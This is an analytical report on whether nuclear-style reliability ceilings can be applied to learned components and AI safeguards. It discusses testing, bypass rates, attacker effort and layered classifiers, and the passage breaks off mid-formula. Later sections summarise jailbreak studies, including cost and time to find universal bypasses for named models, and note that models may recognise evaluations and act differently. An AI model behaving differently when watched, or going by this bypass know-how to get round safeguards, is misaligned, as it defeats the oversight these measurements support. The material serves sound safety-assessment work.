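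A fixed limit can also give operators more reason to argue that demands are rare, because they cannot claim a lower probability of failure on demand (pfd).

### What a ceiling costs

The most common complaint is that 1 in 10,000 is just a round number, and its history supports this to some extent. Littlewood and colleagues trace it to 1991, when the nuclear inspectorate judged that software could be credited with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure if it fully met a demanding set of requirements. The inspectorate thought that 1 in 100,000 would need evidence that engineers could not practicably produce at the time, partly because formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification, were not yet mature enough for industrial use.

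A round number suits the limit because the judgement behind it is coarse, although nobody had shown that 1 in 20,000 was out of reach. At the 2022 workshop, ONR's inspectors said that they scrutinise any software figure more precise than a power of ten. If a system's hardware and software each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, they treat the whole system as 1 in 1,000, although the two together come to about 1 in 500. The limit's age is a bigger problem than its roundness. It rests on the techniques of 1991, so someone needs to check regularly that it still holds.

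A ceiling also discards good evidence. An operator with half a million failure-free tests gets no more credit than one with 46,000, so a sensible operator would stop at 46,000. Further tests raise confidence in the same claim (69,000 would give 99.9%), but ONR asks for only 95 to 99%. In a nuclear plant the loss is modest, because an operator that needs more protection is usually better off spending the money on a second system of a different kind.

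The damage to research may be greater. In a 2013 paper on Adelard's list, Bishop argues that operators could make stronger safety claims by accounting for outside measures that prevent an accident after the software fails, and for engineers fixing faults once they appear. ONR leaves room for better techniques, but a company has little reason to pay for them if it cannot tell how much credit it would get for using them. Littlewood and Strigini worry about a related effect in aviation, where engineers who dismiss statistical evidence may fall back on saying that they followed accepted best practice, which is not good enough for a highly critical system. A ceiling that operators can reach mainly with qualitative evidence carries some of the same risk.

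The best-documented drawback of refusing this credit is that it can distort a plant's risk model. ONR's research report, which drew on 52 documents and workshops with the industry and inspectors, found that analysts often enter a high-confidence figure for software while using best estimates for almost everything else. Suppose a valve has a best-estimate probability of failure on demand of 1 in 20,000, and the software has passed 46,000 tests. At the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the software looks twice as unreliable as the valve. On a best estimate from the same tests, about 1 in 66,000, the valve is more than three times as unreliable as the software. An operator that relied on the first comparison would spend money improving the software when the valve needed it more.

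The consultants found no accepted method for producing best estimates for software too, which would be the obvious solution, and other industries were little help. Railways rely on IEC 61508, the general standard that the nuclear industry already uses, and NASA's detailed methods looked complex and specific to spacecraft. As a partial remedy, the consultants recommended running the model several times with different software figures, including one run in which the software never fails. Engineers can then see which conclusions depend on the software figure and which hardware weaknesses it was hiding. Because the ceiling can stay in the safety case without distorting the model, the distortion is a reason to limit where the ceiling is used, not to abolish it.

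These arguments don't establish 1 in 10,000 as the right ceiling for AI safeguards. That figure looks natural for a reactor because testing time is short, but testing time hardly limits a classifier that answers in a fraction of a second. Doubt about whether the tests resemble real use is a bigger concern for AI safeguards than for reactors, and it points to a stricter ceiling. How strict depends on what other evidence a developer can offer. A regulator could reasonably set the ceiling case by case, unless fixed rules really do hold up better under pressure than assessors do.

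## How much credit a learned component can earn

If any learned component can earn reliability credit under the nuclear rules, it should be one like a neural network that inspects welds for cracks. Nobody is trying to fool it, its inputs come from the plant, its task is narrow, and engineers can define a demand as a cracked weld.

In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study commissioned by ONR, the consultancy Adelard judged it currently infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software. Its main reasons were the difficulty of defining what the component should do and the limits of testing, which it called effectively insurmountable for all but the simplest applications.

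The judgement is mostly about evidence. Adelard concludes that nobody can at present show that AI components meet the levels expected of conventional technology. This version of the judgement is the one that matters for a ceiling on claims, because a network might miss only one crack in 10,000 without anyone being able to prove it.

### Why learned components earn less than software

Assessors of conventional software compare what a program does with a specification of what it should do. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a person in a video, because it would have to cover every unclear case, such as a reflection or a leg sticking out from behind a pillar. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the right answer for every input, they could probably program it directly, without AI. In practice the training examples serve as the specification, and it is hard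 to check that they match what the designers intended.

This weakens both kinds of evidence that ONR asks for. On the production side, good practice for AI is still changing quickly, and following it would achieve less than following conventional practice does for conventional software. Conventional practice works partly by catching mistakes at each stage before they reach the next, but a trained network has no line of code that engineers could trace back to a mistaken requirement. Independent examiners also have less to examine. They can use static analysis to show that the program running the network will not crash, but not whether the network recognises a crack in a weld, so they must rely mostly on testing to assess the trained model itself.

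Testers of conventional software rely on knowing roughly what happens between their tests. If a trip system should act above 300 degrees and behaves correctly at 299 and 301, an engineer who has read the code has little reason to worry about 350. But a neural network may get two similar images right and an image in between wrong. Adelard notes that defects in AI algorithms can turn up far from the boundaries where a tester normally looks.

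The problem is worse when inputs are unlike the training data. Safety components have to work during faults, but faults are rare, so the training data contains few examples of them. A leak detector may have trained on thousands of hours of dry pipework and a few minutes of leaks. A network can also learn something irrelevant. Adelard describes a medical network that learns to recognise the name of the hospital on a scan, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. Test scans from the same collection would not reveal the mistake.

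Ideally, a network would flag unfamiliar inputs. Many models produce a confidence score, but Adelard advises against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness, because developers build them from the same training data.

Good test results may no longer apply after the developer retrains the component. After an ordinary bug fix, engineers can work out which parts of the program the change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. But retraining can change a network's behaviour on inputs that have nothing to do with the fix, and even reordering the same training data can have a significant effect. Adelard therefore expects any change to the training to require complete revalidation in most cases.

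Retesting a classifier after retraining may take less work than it sounds. Someone has to label each test image, but the labels stay valid, and the retrained network can process the images quickly. Keeping the tests independent is harder. If developers retrain a network because it failed on 20 test images, and continue until it passes, those images have in effect become training data. Developers who retrain frequently need a supply of fresh test cases, which may not exist for rare faults.

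ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is slightly less strict. It says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and that developers should have a proportionate way to assess the impact of each change. That is reasonable for a change elsewhere in the plant that doesn't affect the network or its inputs. It is less convincing for a retrained network, because if nobody can predict the impact of retraining, there is little to base a partial assessment on.

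### What existing rules imply

Adelard expects AI components to go through the same two-legged justification as other computer-based systems. If a learned component cannot meet the standards that normally earn more credit, ONR's default probability of failure on demand of about 3 in 10 would seem to apply.

This is an inference, and ONR has not stated it in its guide or its sandbox reports. The guide also leaves some ways around it. An operator who cannot fully comply with a standard may justify another approach and, if necessary, compensate with other measures. Where no reliability data exist, ONR asks for a case-by-case analysis that includes precedents and, for complex items, an independent assessment. The rules for AI may also change. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier Adelard study, found the regulator's top-level principles strong but concluded that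 the guidance beneath them would need interpretation for AI. Adelard now suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs for AI with more detailed arguments about particular properties of the system.

ONR's nearest statement on the subject is, if anything, stricter than the default. In 2023 it ran a regulatory sandbox with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology without making a formal decision. One group considered a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, the group did not think a numerical claim could currently be made for an AI component. It worried that reliability figures could encourage the wrong behaviour,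 and noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level (SIL) had failed.

"No numerical claim" could mean no credit at all, or that the safety case should rest on something other than a number. The same group thought long industrial service might support lower reliability claims for robots containing AI, which suggests it did not mean to rule out all credit. ONR and the Environment Agency say none of the findings is a formal regulatory position.

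Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) also grades risk without estimating how often a system will fail. The grade depends on how badly a failure would affect safety and whether operators or ordinary monitors would notice it. A safety-critical use gets a medium rating if failures are detectable and a high one if they are not. Risk tables usually include the frequency of failure, but Adelard left it out because it may be hard to determine for AI algorithms. The likelihood of failure on unfamiliar inputs is especially hard to estimate, and it can change when the developer retrains the model.

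Other fields have also tended to limit learned components by type of use. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency anticipated limits on applications whose learned parts would need one of the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment. Those levels cover failures that could destroy an aircraft or cause serious or fatal injuries. The agency planned to revisit the restriction as it gained experience. The restriction would in effect cap how much can depend on a learned component, without specifying a failure probability.

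The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, comes a little closer to setting a numerical limit. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in systems at SIL 2 and above, which leaves SIL 1, where the pfd is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. But that recommendation covers one narrow use of AI and predates most modern neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technologies into three classes according to how far existing safety standards can cover them. None of these documents, nor ONR's sandbox reports, sets a numerical ceiling for learned components in general, though another industry's rules might.

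### Whether tests could support a modest claim

Claims at this end of the scale require few tests. Just 44 tests without a failure support a pfd of 1 in 10 at 99% confidence, and 13 support the default of 3 in 10. Even a company with little footage of real leaks could probably find or stage 44 leaks.

The tests still have to resemble real demands. If all 44 took place in daylight, they would not reveal a detector that fails in the dark. Engineers who think of darkness can run another 44 tests at night, but they cannot plan tests for conditions nobody has thought of.

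A modest claim leaves some room for those. Let p be the pfd under the conditions that the tests cover, and u the share of real demands that fall outside them. If the component fails on every one of these unfamiliar demands, then

overall pfd = p × (1 − u) + u

| Claimed pfd | pfd shown under tested conditions | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence | Unfamiliar demands allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
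| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 90 | about 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | about 920 | about 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 92,000 | about 0.005% |

Experienced engineers might be willing to say that their tests cover 95% of the ways a particular pipe can leak, but few would claim 99.995% coverage for anything seen through a camera. A pfd of 1 in 10 therefore looks achievable for a narrow task in a stable environment, and 1 in 100 might be possible in the simplest cases. These figures are a judgement about what the evidence could support, not what inspectors would accept today, because ONR asks for more than test results.

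Some researchers think that assessors can do better than counting clean tests. An approach from 2021 by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. The assessor divides the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should get the same answer. Operating data give an estimate of how often inputs fall into each cell. The assessor then tries many small variations within a cell and measures the share that the classifier gets wrong. The overall estimate is

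chance of error = sum over all cells of (chance that an input falls in the cell × share of the cell that the classifier gets wrong)

Suppose there are only three groups of cells. Clear images make up 90% of inputs, and the classifier gets 0.1% of them wrong. Dim images make up 9%, with 1% wrong, and images through steam make up 1%, with 20% wrong. The overall error rate is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0038, or about 1 error in 260 inputs. More than half of the errors come from images through steam, so the developer knows to work on those.

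The method partly answers Adelard's objection that testers do not know what happens between their tests, because the assessor also examines the inputs between them. The method's weak point is the operational profile. Images have far more possible cells than anyone could examine, so assessors have to sample the cells and work with a compressed description of the images, which adds uncertainty. A situation that never appears in the operating data may also get an estimated probability close to zero, and it then adds almost nothing to the total, however badly the classifier handles it.

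An error rate across all inputs is also different from a pfd. If one image in 1,000 shows a leak, a classifier that misses every leak can still be right 99.9% of the time. To estimate the pfd, the assessor needs a profile of the leaks alone, but images of leaks are the scarcest.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a more recent paper by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a broader method called AMLAS. The developer constructs an argument at each stage, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. A reliability estimate can be part of the evidence, but the case does not rest on one figure. ONR drew on the method in its 2026 sandbox.

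### Making the case without a reliability figure

Because the component is so hard to justify, Adelard recommends focusing on the system around it. The report gives three arguments, and an operator can use different ones for different hazards.

The simplest argument is that the plant can tolerate anything the component does. For example, a network might adjust the flow through a valve to reduce wear, while a mechanical stop keeps the flow within a safe range. Engineers then don't need to know how often the network chooses badly. Adelard observes that a random number generator would be just as safe in its place, so the operator also has to show that the network is worth having. The argument suits simple outputs such as valve positions, but it does not work for a trip system, because one of the two possible outputs is to do nothing, which is dangerous during a fault.

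Alternatively, the operator can accept that a wrong output may be dangerous and rely on something else to prevent the harm, such as a conventional circuit that could override the network whenever the temperature left a safe range. The reliability credit would then go to the circuit, but the network's error rate would still matter because it determines how often the circuit has to act. If the network makes ten dangerous errors a year and the safety target is one accident in 1,000 years, the circuit needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. At one error a year, 1 in 1,000 is enough. An operator who cannot estimate the error rate has to assume a high one and build stronger protection.

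Such a monitor can check whether a temperature is safe, but it usually cannot check whether the network's answer is right. If it could, the operator would probably use it instead of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also favour guarding AI with simpler, conventionally engineered parts. They acknowledge that this is difficult for a self-driving car, where the guard may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles. A human supervisor can replace the monitor, but Adelard warns that this works only if they can spot the problem and bring the system to a safe state in time.

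The remaining argument is that the AI removes a larger risk than it creates. A robot that sorts radioactive waste may occasionally put an item in the wrong container, but it spares workers a dose of radiation. The operator still needs to estimate how often the robot fails, although a rough estimate may be enough. If the manual job seriously injures someone once in 100 years, the operator has to be confident that the robot would do less harm than that, which is much easier than proving a rate of once in 10,000 years. The argument fails if recovering from the robot's mistakes is more dangerous than the original job, and it is weak if a conventional machine could remove the same risk.

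### What the companies proposed in 2026

ONR's second sandbox ended in March 2026 and covered weld inspection and nuclear waste handling. All the networks learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in use. The performance figures ONR gives for three tasks translate into the following failure rates.

| Task | Performance | Failure rate | Other protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find unacceptable defects in X-ray images of welds | Target of 90% detection at 95% confidence | 1 in 10 | A radiographer reviews the films with unacceptable defects and samples the cleared ones |
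| Judge how runny waste sludge is from video of falling drops | Target of at least two drops in every three | 1 in 3 | Qualified staff decide how far to fill the storage skip |
| Pick out particular items of waste | About 80% detection at present | 1 in 5 | A gamma detector checks the items picked out |

These give an idea of the scale, though they are not pfd claims for safety systems. The sludge target is slightly worse even than the default of 3 in 10.

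The weld target matches the current industry standard, and a network could meet it by finding 29 defects in a row. Suitable defects are hard to get because good manufacturing produces so few. Developers may have to use synthetic images or images from elsewhere, and must then show that these resemble the real ones. Suppose 100 welds in a batch of 5,000 have unacceptable defects. At 90% detection, the network would clear ten of them, and a radiographer who rechecked a tenth of the cleared films would see about one of those ten. A human inspector with the same detection rate would also miss ten, but the network's misses are more likely to share a feature, such as one type of pore at one angle.

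In the waste-sorting proposal, ONR describes the gamma detector as verifying items that the AI has identified. The detector could therefore catch an item that the network picked out by mistake, but an item that the network overlooked might never reach it. The existing manual process combines careful inspection with gamma checks and sends no items to the wrong place, and the company wants to keep that record while working faster. If the network detected 80% of items, the company would need another way to catch the other 20%.

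ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it stressed that this was not a formal position and that the result would depend on the detailed design. It also reported early signs that suitable safety and architectural design may allow operators to demonstrate adequate safety for systems containing AI in some applications. ONR was discussing the whole system, so its more hopeful view does not contradict Adelard's verdict on the component. A plant could be safe enough as a whole even if its learned component earned no reliability credit.

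Adelard's timetable is also gradual. Under its route map, regulators would accept the first AI components for low-integrity uses within one to five years, and operators could justify critical ones in three to ten, depending on the industry's appetite and the pace of research. Adelard considers the British nuclear industry to be early in the first phase, which is to identify the gaps.

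## What a failure rate means when an attacker chooses the inputs

Nobody chooses which cracks a weld-inspection network will see, but attackers choose many of the requests that reach an AI safeguard. To measure how well a safeguard holds up, researchers attack it and report the bypass rate, the share of attempts that get through. (Papers usually call this the attack success rate.)

A bypass rate is an average over the attempts that one team of testers happened to make, while a probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over the demands a system meets in use. The two look similar, and a developer could easily put a bypass rate into a safety case as if it were a pfd.

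### No fixed mix of inputs

Improving a classifier changes its operational profile, the mix of inputs it receives, because attackers give up on inputs that no longer work and look for ones that do. A reactor's coolant, by contrast, overheats in the same ways however good the trip system is.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) ran into this problem in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, when they tried to extend the mathematics of reliability to computer break-ins. In their analogy, a breach corresponds to a failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and the population of attackers to the conditions of use. The last match is the weakest, because reliability engineers assume that they could in principle list every input a system might receive, even if the list would be impossibly long. An attacker may succeed by inventing an input that nobody has imagined, and will drop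 a line of attack that seems exhausted. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has the fixed profile of use that reliability calculations rely on.

One safeguard can therefore have many bypass rates. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a classifier had a bypass rate of 0.03 under one attack and 0.19 under another. The result also depends on what the testers count as a success. In 2026 two groups attacked Claude Fable 5 with automated tools and reached conclusions that sound contradictory. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models and found no universal bypass for Fable 5. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, made hundreds of thousands of attempts on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful aims, and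 concluded that both models remain reliably breakable under sustained pressure.

FAR.AI counted a bypass as universal only if it was reusable and worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyber attack. Franco counted individual attempts that a panel of three judge models had confirmed, across ten categories of harm. Both results can therefore be true, but neither is the failure rate of Fable 5's safeguards.

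It can even be unclear which requests are demands. An overheating reactor is always a demand on the trip system. But many requests about computer security are routine when they come from a professional hired to test a company's defences, and dangerous when they come from a criminal. Anthropic calls these requests "high-risk dual use" and says that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one, meaning who is doing the work and with what authority. For Fable 5, it expects to block them all until it can better limit access to known good users. That makes demands easier to count but causes more false alarms. Once Anthropic starts admitting vetted users, the pfd will also depend on how good the vetting is.

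Littlewood and colleagues thought probability still had some use despite these difficulties. A system's owner may care little whether an unforeseen input came from an ingenious attacker or from nature, and can hold a degree of belief about either. For AI safeguards, a bypass rate works tolerably as a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for people who make a harmful request once, in plain words, and leave when the model refuses. A developer could sample such requests from its own logs. The rate works less well for people who keep trying after a refusal.

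Test evidence can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, described a few cases in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently once in use.

### Repeated attempts

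Suppose a safeguard really does stop all but 1 in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost certain |
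| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A program that sends one request a second makes 10,000 attempts in less than three hours, while a trip system that acts once a year would take 10,000 years to receive as many demands.

The pfd now depends on what counts as one demand. If each request is a demand, the safeguard in the middle row has a pfd of 1 in 10,000. If each attacker is a demand and makes 10,000 attempts, the pfd is 63%, which is worse than the 3 in 10 that ONR assigns to a computer with no justification. Counting by attacker reflects the harm better, because someone who wants a particular set of instructions only has to get them once. For a pfd of 1 in 10,000 per attacker, the chance of failure per attempt would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Demonstrating this rate at 99% confidence would take about 460 million attempts without a success.

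Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose nine attackers in ten have an approach that will never work, and the tenth succeeds on 1 attempt in 1,000. The average success rate on first attempts is still 1 in 10,000. But after 10,000 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent.

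An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed much sooner. If the chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises by another 1 in 10,000 with every failure, the attacker reaches an even chance of a breach after about 120 attempts, compared with about 6,900 without learning. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who works through a finite list of passwords. Each wrong guess has value because it shortens the list, which the attacker could sell to someone else.

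Account controls and detection after the event deserve some credit because they reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a company bans an account after ten blocked requests, for example, 10,000 blocked attempts require 1,000 accounts. A tester with unlimited access would not measure this protection.

Attackers can also switch models. FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others until they find one weak enough, settle for something less severe or attract the attention of security staff. This undermines the basic calculation, which multiplies the demand frequency by the pfd as if the two were independent. A developer that strengthens its safeguard may see fewer harmful requests because attackers have moved to a competitor. That would improve the developer's safety case without necessarily reducing total harm.

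### After someone finds a bypass

A successful attack often makes the next one easy. Littlewood and colleagues note that after a first breach, some vulnerabilities allow many more with little effort, so breaches arrive in clusters.

The service that receives 100 harmful requests a day and misses 1 in 10,000 lets through about 3.7 a year. If someone publishes a bypass that works three times in four, a tenth of the people making harmful requests adopt it, and the developer needs a week to fix it, about 53 harmful requests get through that week. That is more than the safeguard would otherwise miss in 14 years. For anyone using the bypass, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 4, although the safeguard hasn't changed.

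Averaged over the year, the pfd is about 1 in 650. Halving the classifier's ordinary miss rate would have prevented fewer than two of the year's roughly 56 failures, while fixing the bypass within a day would have prevented 45. A long test of the classifier before release measures its ordinary miss rate but not how quickly the developer will fix a bypass.

Nuclear engineers have a way to deal with this for hardware. A broken relay stays broken until someone finds and repairs it, so its effect on the pfd depends on how long that takes. ONR expects operators to justify their repair times when they claim credit for detecting faults. If a fault would go unnoticed in operation, they should assume it exists until the next test that would detect it. A bypass that an attacker keeps secret is this kind of fault, so under ONR's rule a developer would have to assume that attackers can use it until someone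 runs a test that could find it.

Companies can usually fix a bypass once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

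Anthropic has also drafted a scale for grading such reports. It scores how much a bypass adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A bypass gets full marks on the last measure if it is already public and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or only a trusted reporter knows it, so a leak raises its severity grade.

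Severity can also fall. In one of Anthropic's examples, a bypass lets a model find a software flaw called Log4Shell. The bypass would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but its severity rating is now zero because every scanner detects it. A safety case that included such a bypass would need updating even if the model and its safeguards had not changed.

The outlook is worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot fix a bypass in copies that other people run, so the failure rate for those copies can stay near 1 permanently.

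### How long expert testers needed

A bypass rate depends heavily on the attacker, so some testers instead report how long they took to break the safeguard. In the tests behind its trends report, AISI sought a universal bypass that extracts forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It had found one for every system it had tested.

The report compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both were tested for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. AISI expects a novice would have taken far longer.

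Part of that difference comes from what other people had already published. It took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, and 7 hours to develop a new bypass for the later one. The later system withstood the known methods, which is progress, but if someone published the new bypass, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

The progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time needed to bypass safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found that basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems, and that some harmful requests needed no bypass at all. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI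 thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

FAR.AI's 2026 study measured effort by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal bypass with its automated toolkit. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyber attack alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding a universal bypass cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

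That last figure is a lower limit, and it applies only to the attacks in the toolkit. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some of the models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal bypasses. Other evidence suggests that even the best defences remain fragile. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had got past a restriction on Fable 5 soon after its release in June.

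The best-defended systems have probably become harder to break since 2024, at least for biological misuse. How much harder is difficult to tell, because AISI counts expert hours, FAR.AI counts dollars and Franco counts successful attempts. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass them, with separate results for each way a company offers a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms.

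### Effort in place of probability

In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by attackers' effort. They argue that time alone is a poor measure because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort can include money, hours, skill, prior practice on another system, and even bribing an employee, where success depends on the size of the bribe.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, they define the security function as

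R(e) = P(E > e)

The chance that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort e corresponds to the chance, in reliability theory, that a machine survives to a given age.

Unlike a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the measure separates how much effort a safeguard can withstand from how much effort attackers will spend. Testers can study the first, but the second depends on conditions outside the test.

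A ceiling on effort would limit how much resistance a developer could claim for a safeguard in a safety case. If the ceiling were ten hours of expert work, the developer would have to assume that anyone willing to spend longer gets through, even if the safeguard had lasted longer in tests. The rest of the safety case would have to account for those people. Other versions are possible, and the figures in this table are only illustrations.

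| What the ceiling limits | Strongest claim allowed | What the rest of the case must assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert time | The safeguard withstands 10 hours of expert work | More persistent experts get through |
| Money | The safeguard withstands a $10,000 attack | Better-funded attackers get through |
| Time without a known bypass | A universal bypass is in circulation for at least 7 days a year | The safeguard gives no protection on those days |

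In the last row, if every attacker knows the bypass and it always works, seven days of circulation a year gives an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 50, before counting ordinary misses. For the average to be 1 in 10,000, the bypass could circulate for no more than 53 minutes a year.

The other two rows can be converted to a pfd only if the developer knows how persistent attackers are. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get dangerous help. Of these, 950 give up within an hour, another 45 within ten hours, and 5 keep going. With a ceiling of ten hours, the safety case has to assume that 5 succeed, a pfd of 1 in 200 per attacker. With a ceiling of one hour, it has to assume that 50 succeed, a pfd of 1 in 20. Littlewood and colleagues left this half of the problem aside, partly because such data are hard to obtain. A developer could learn something about persistence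 from its logs, but they would not include practice on another company's model.

Measuring the effort needed for a breach also requires long tests. In the simplest model, every further hour of attack has the same chance of success. If testers spend T hours without a breach, they can claim at 99% confidence that the average effort needed is at least T divided by 4.6 hours. To claim that an attacker with ten hours has only a 1 in 100 chance of success, they would need about 4,600 hours without a breach. A well-funded bounty programme might manage that if it recorded the hours of people who found nothing. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 experts working full time for a year.

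Single results are much less informative. Under the same model, one breach after 7 hours gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 140 hours for the average time to breach. If AISI's two systems were equally hard to break on average, the times from one test of each would still differ by a factor of at least 40 about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

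The assumption of a constant chance of success is doubtful too. The chance rises as attackers learn and falls as they run out of ideas. An hour of an expert's time is also not a stable unit of effort when software can take over the expert's work. Effort was already hard to measure in the 1990s. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and rewards.

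Effort is still the better way to report a test. A regulator can learn who attacked and how hard they tried from "an expert broke it in 7 hours", but not from "the bypass rate was 3%". Littlewood and colleagues advised beginning with systems that need only modest security, because researchers would see enough breaches there to learn from. AISI's results suggest that researchers would see plenty of breaches in AI safeguards. However, a safety case also has to include an estimate of how often harm will occur, which requires knowing how persistent attackers are and how long a bypass stays in use.

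### What the nuclear ceiling assumes about attackers

ONR has also had to consider attackers, because a saboteur could disable a trip system and cause the fault it guards against at the same time. Multiplying a fault frequency by a probability of failure on demand makes no sense if one person can arrange both events. ONR's guide to computer-based systems covers cyber attack in a separate appendix, which sets no reliability figure or claim limit.

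The appendix sets out protective arrangements instead. Operators should choose equipment that is not vulnerable to attack where reasonably practicable, control who can reach it, keep track of every authorised device and program, and avoid connections to outside networks. They should test the controls where practicable, for instance with simulated attacks, and plan for incidents. The aim is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. ONR does ask operators to give each system a security class, but operators use the class to decide where to concentrate their effort, and it is not a probability of resisting attack.

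In practice, the nuclear ceiling of 1 in 10,000 covers accidental demands on a system that other measures are supposed to keep attackers away from. Someone could argue that it also includes attacks, because the main text of the guide describes computer-based systems as more vulnerable to "systematic failure, including cyber-attack" due to their complexity. But the guide offers no way to include attackers in the figure. The statistical tests that ONR recommends draw on plant conditions in proportion to how often they occur, and nobody knows how often a new kind of attack will occur.

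Most of those measures won't work for a public chatbot, because it has to accept requests from strangers. ONR also wants security features to depend on updates as little as practicable, because threats change faster than operators can safely modify the software. AI developers instead rely on quick fixes. This is reasonable because a bypass can do a lot of damage in a week, but each fix changes the system that earlier tests measured.

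The nuclear industry has not shown that 1 in 10,000 works as a ceiling against attackers, so a regulator cannot justify using it for AI safeguards on that ground. Supporters of a ceiling can reasonably reply that they don't need the nuclear number. Strong reliability claims are less credible when there is an attacker than they are for a reactor trip system, so there is more reason to limit them, even if nobody can derive what the limit should be.

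Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a given attacker has a bypass that works three times in four. The chance of failure against that attacker is then at least 7.5%, or about 1 in 13, even if the safeguard stops everything else. An estimate of 1 in 10 is not pessimistic for a skilled attacker, given that AISI had broken every system it tested. Passing any number of tests on ordinary harmful requests would not remove this doubt.

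The 1 in 10 is a guess, though, so any ceiling based on it would be too. ONR's figure is also a judgement, but engineers can check a trip system against it with representative tests. No such test exists for a safeguard that attackers study. That could be a reason to refuse any numerical claim, as the group in ONR's first sandbox did for the AI in a glovebox robot. If a regulator does set a ceiling for determined attackers, it should limit developers to much weaker claims than the nuclear one allows. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would suggest that a developer could reach that figure with enough evidence, but nobody knows what that evidence would be.

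## Whether layered safeguards may be multiplied together

A determined attacker can probably get past any one AI safeguard, so a developer who needs to make a strong reliability claim will want to combine several. If three classifiers each miss 1 harmful request in 100, multiplying their miss rates gives 1 in a million. As with redundant hardware, this figure is correct only if the classifiers fail independently.

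### How much correlation the product can stand

If two layers face the same demands and fail with probabilities p1 and p2, the chance that both fail is exactly

joint failure = p1 p2 + r √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

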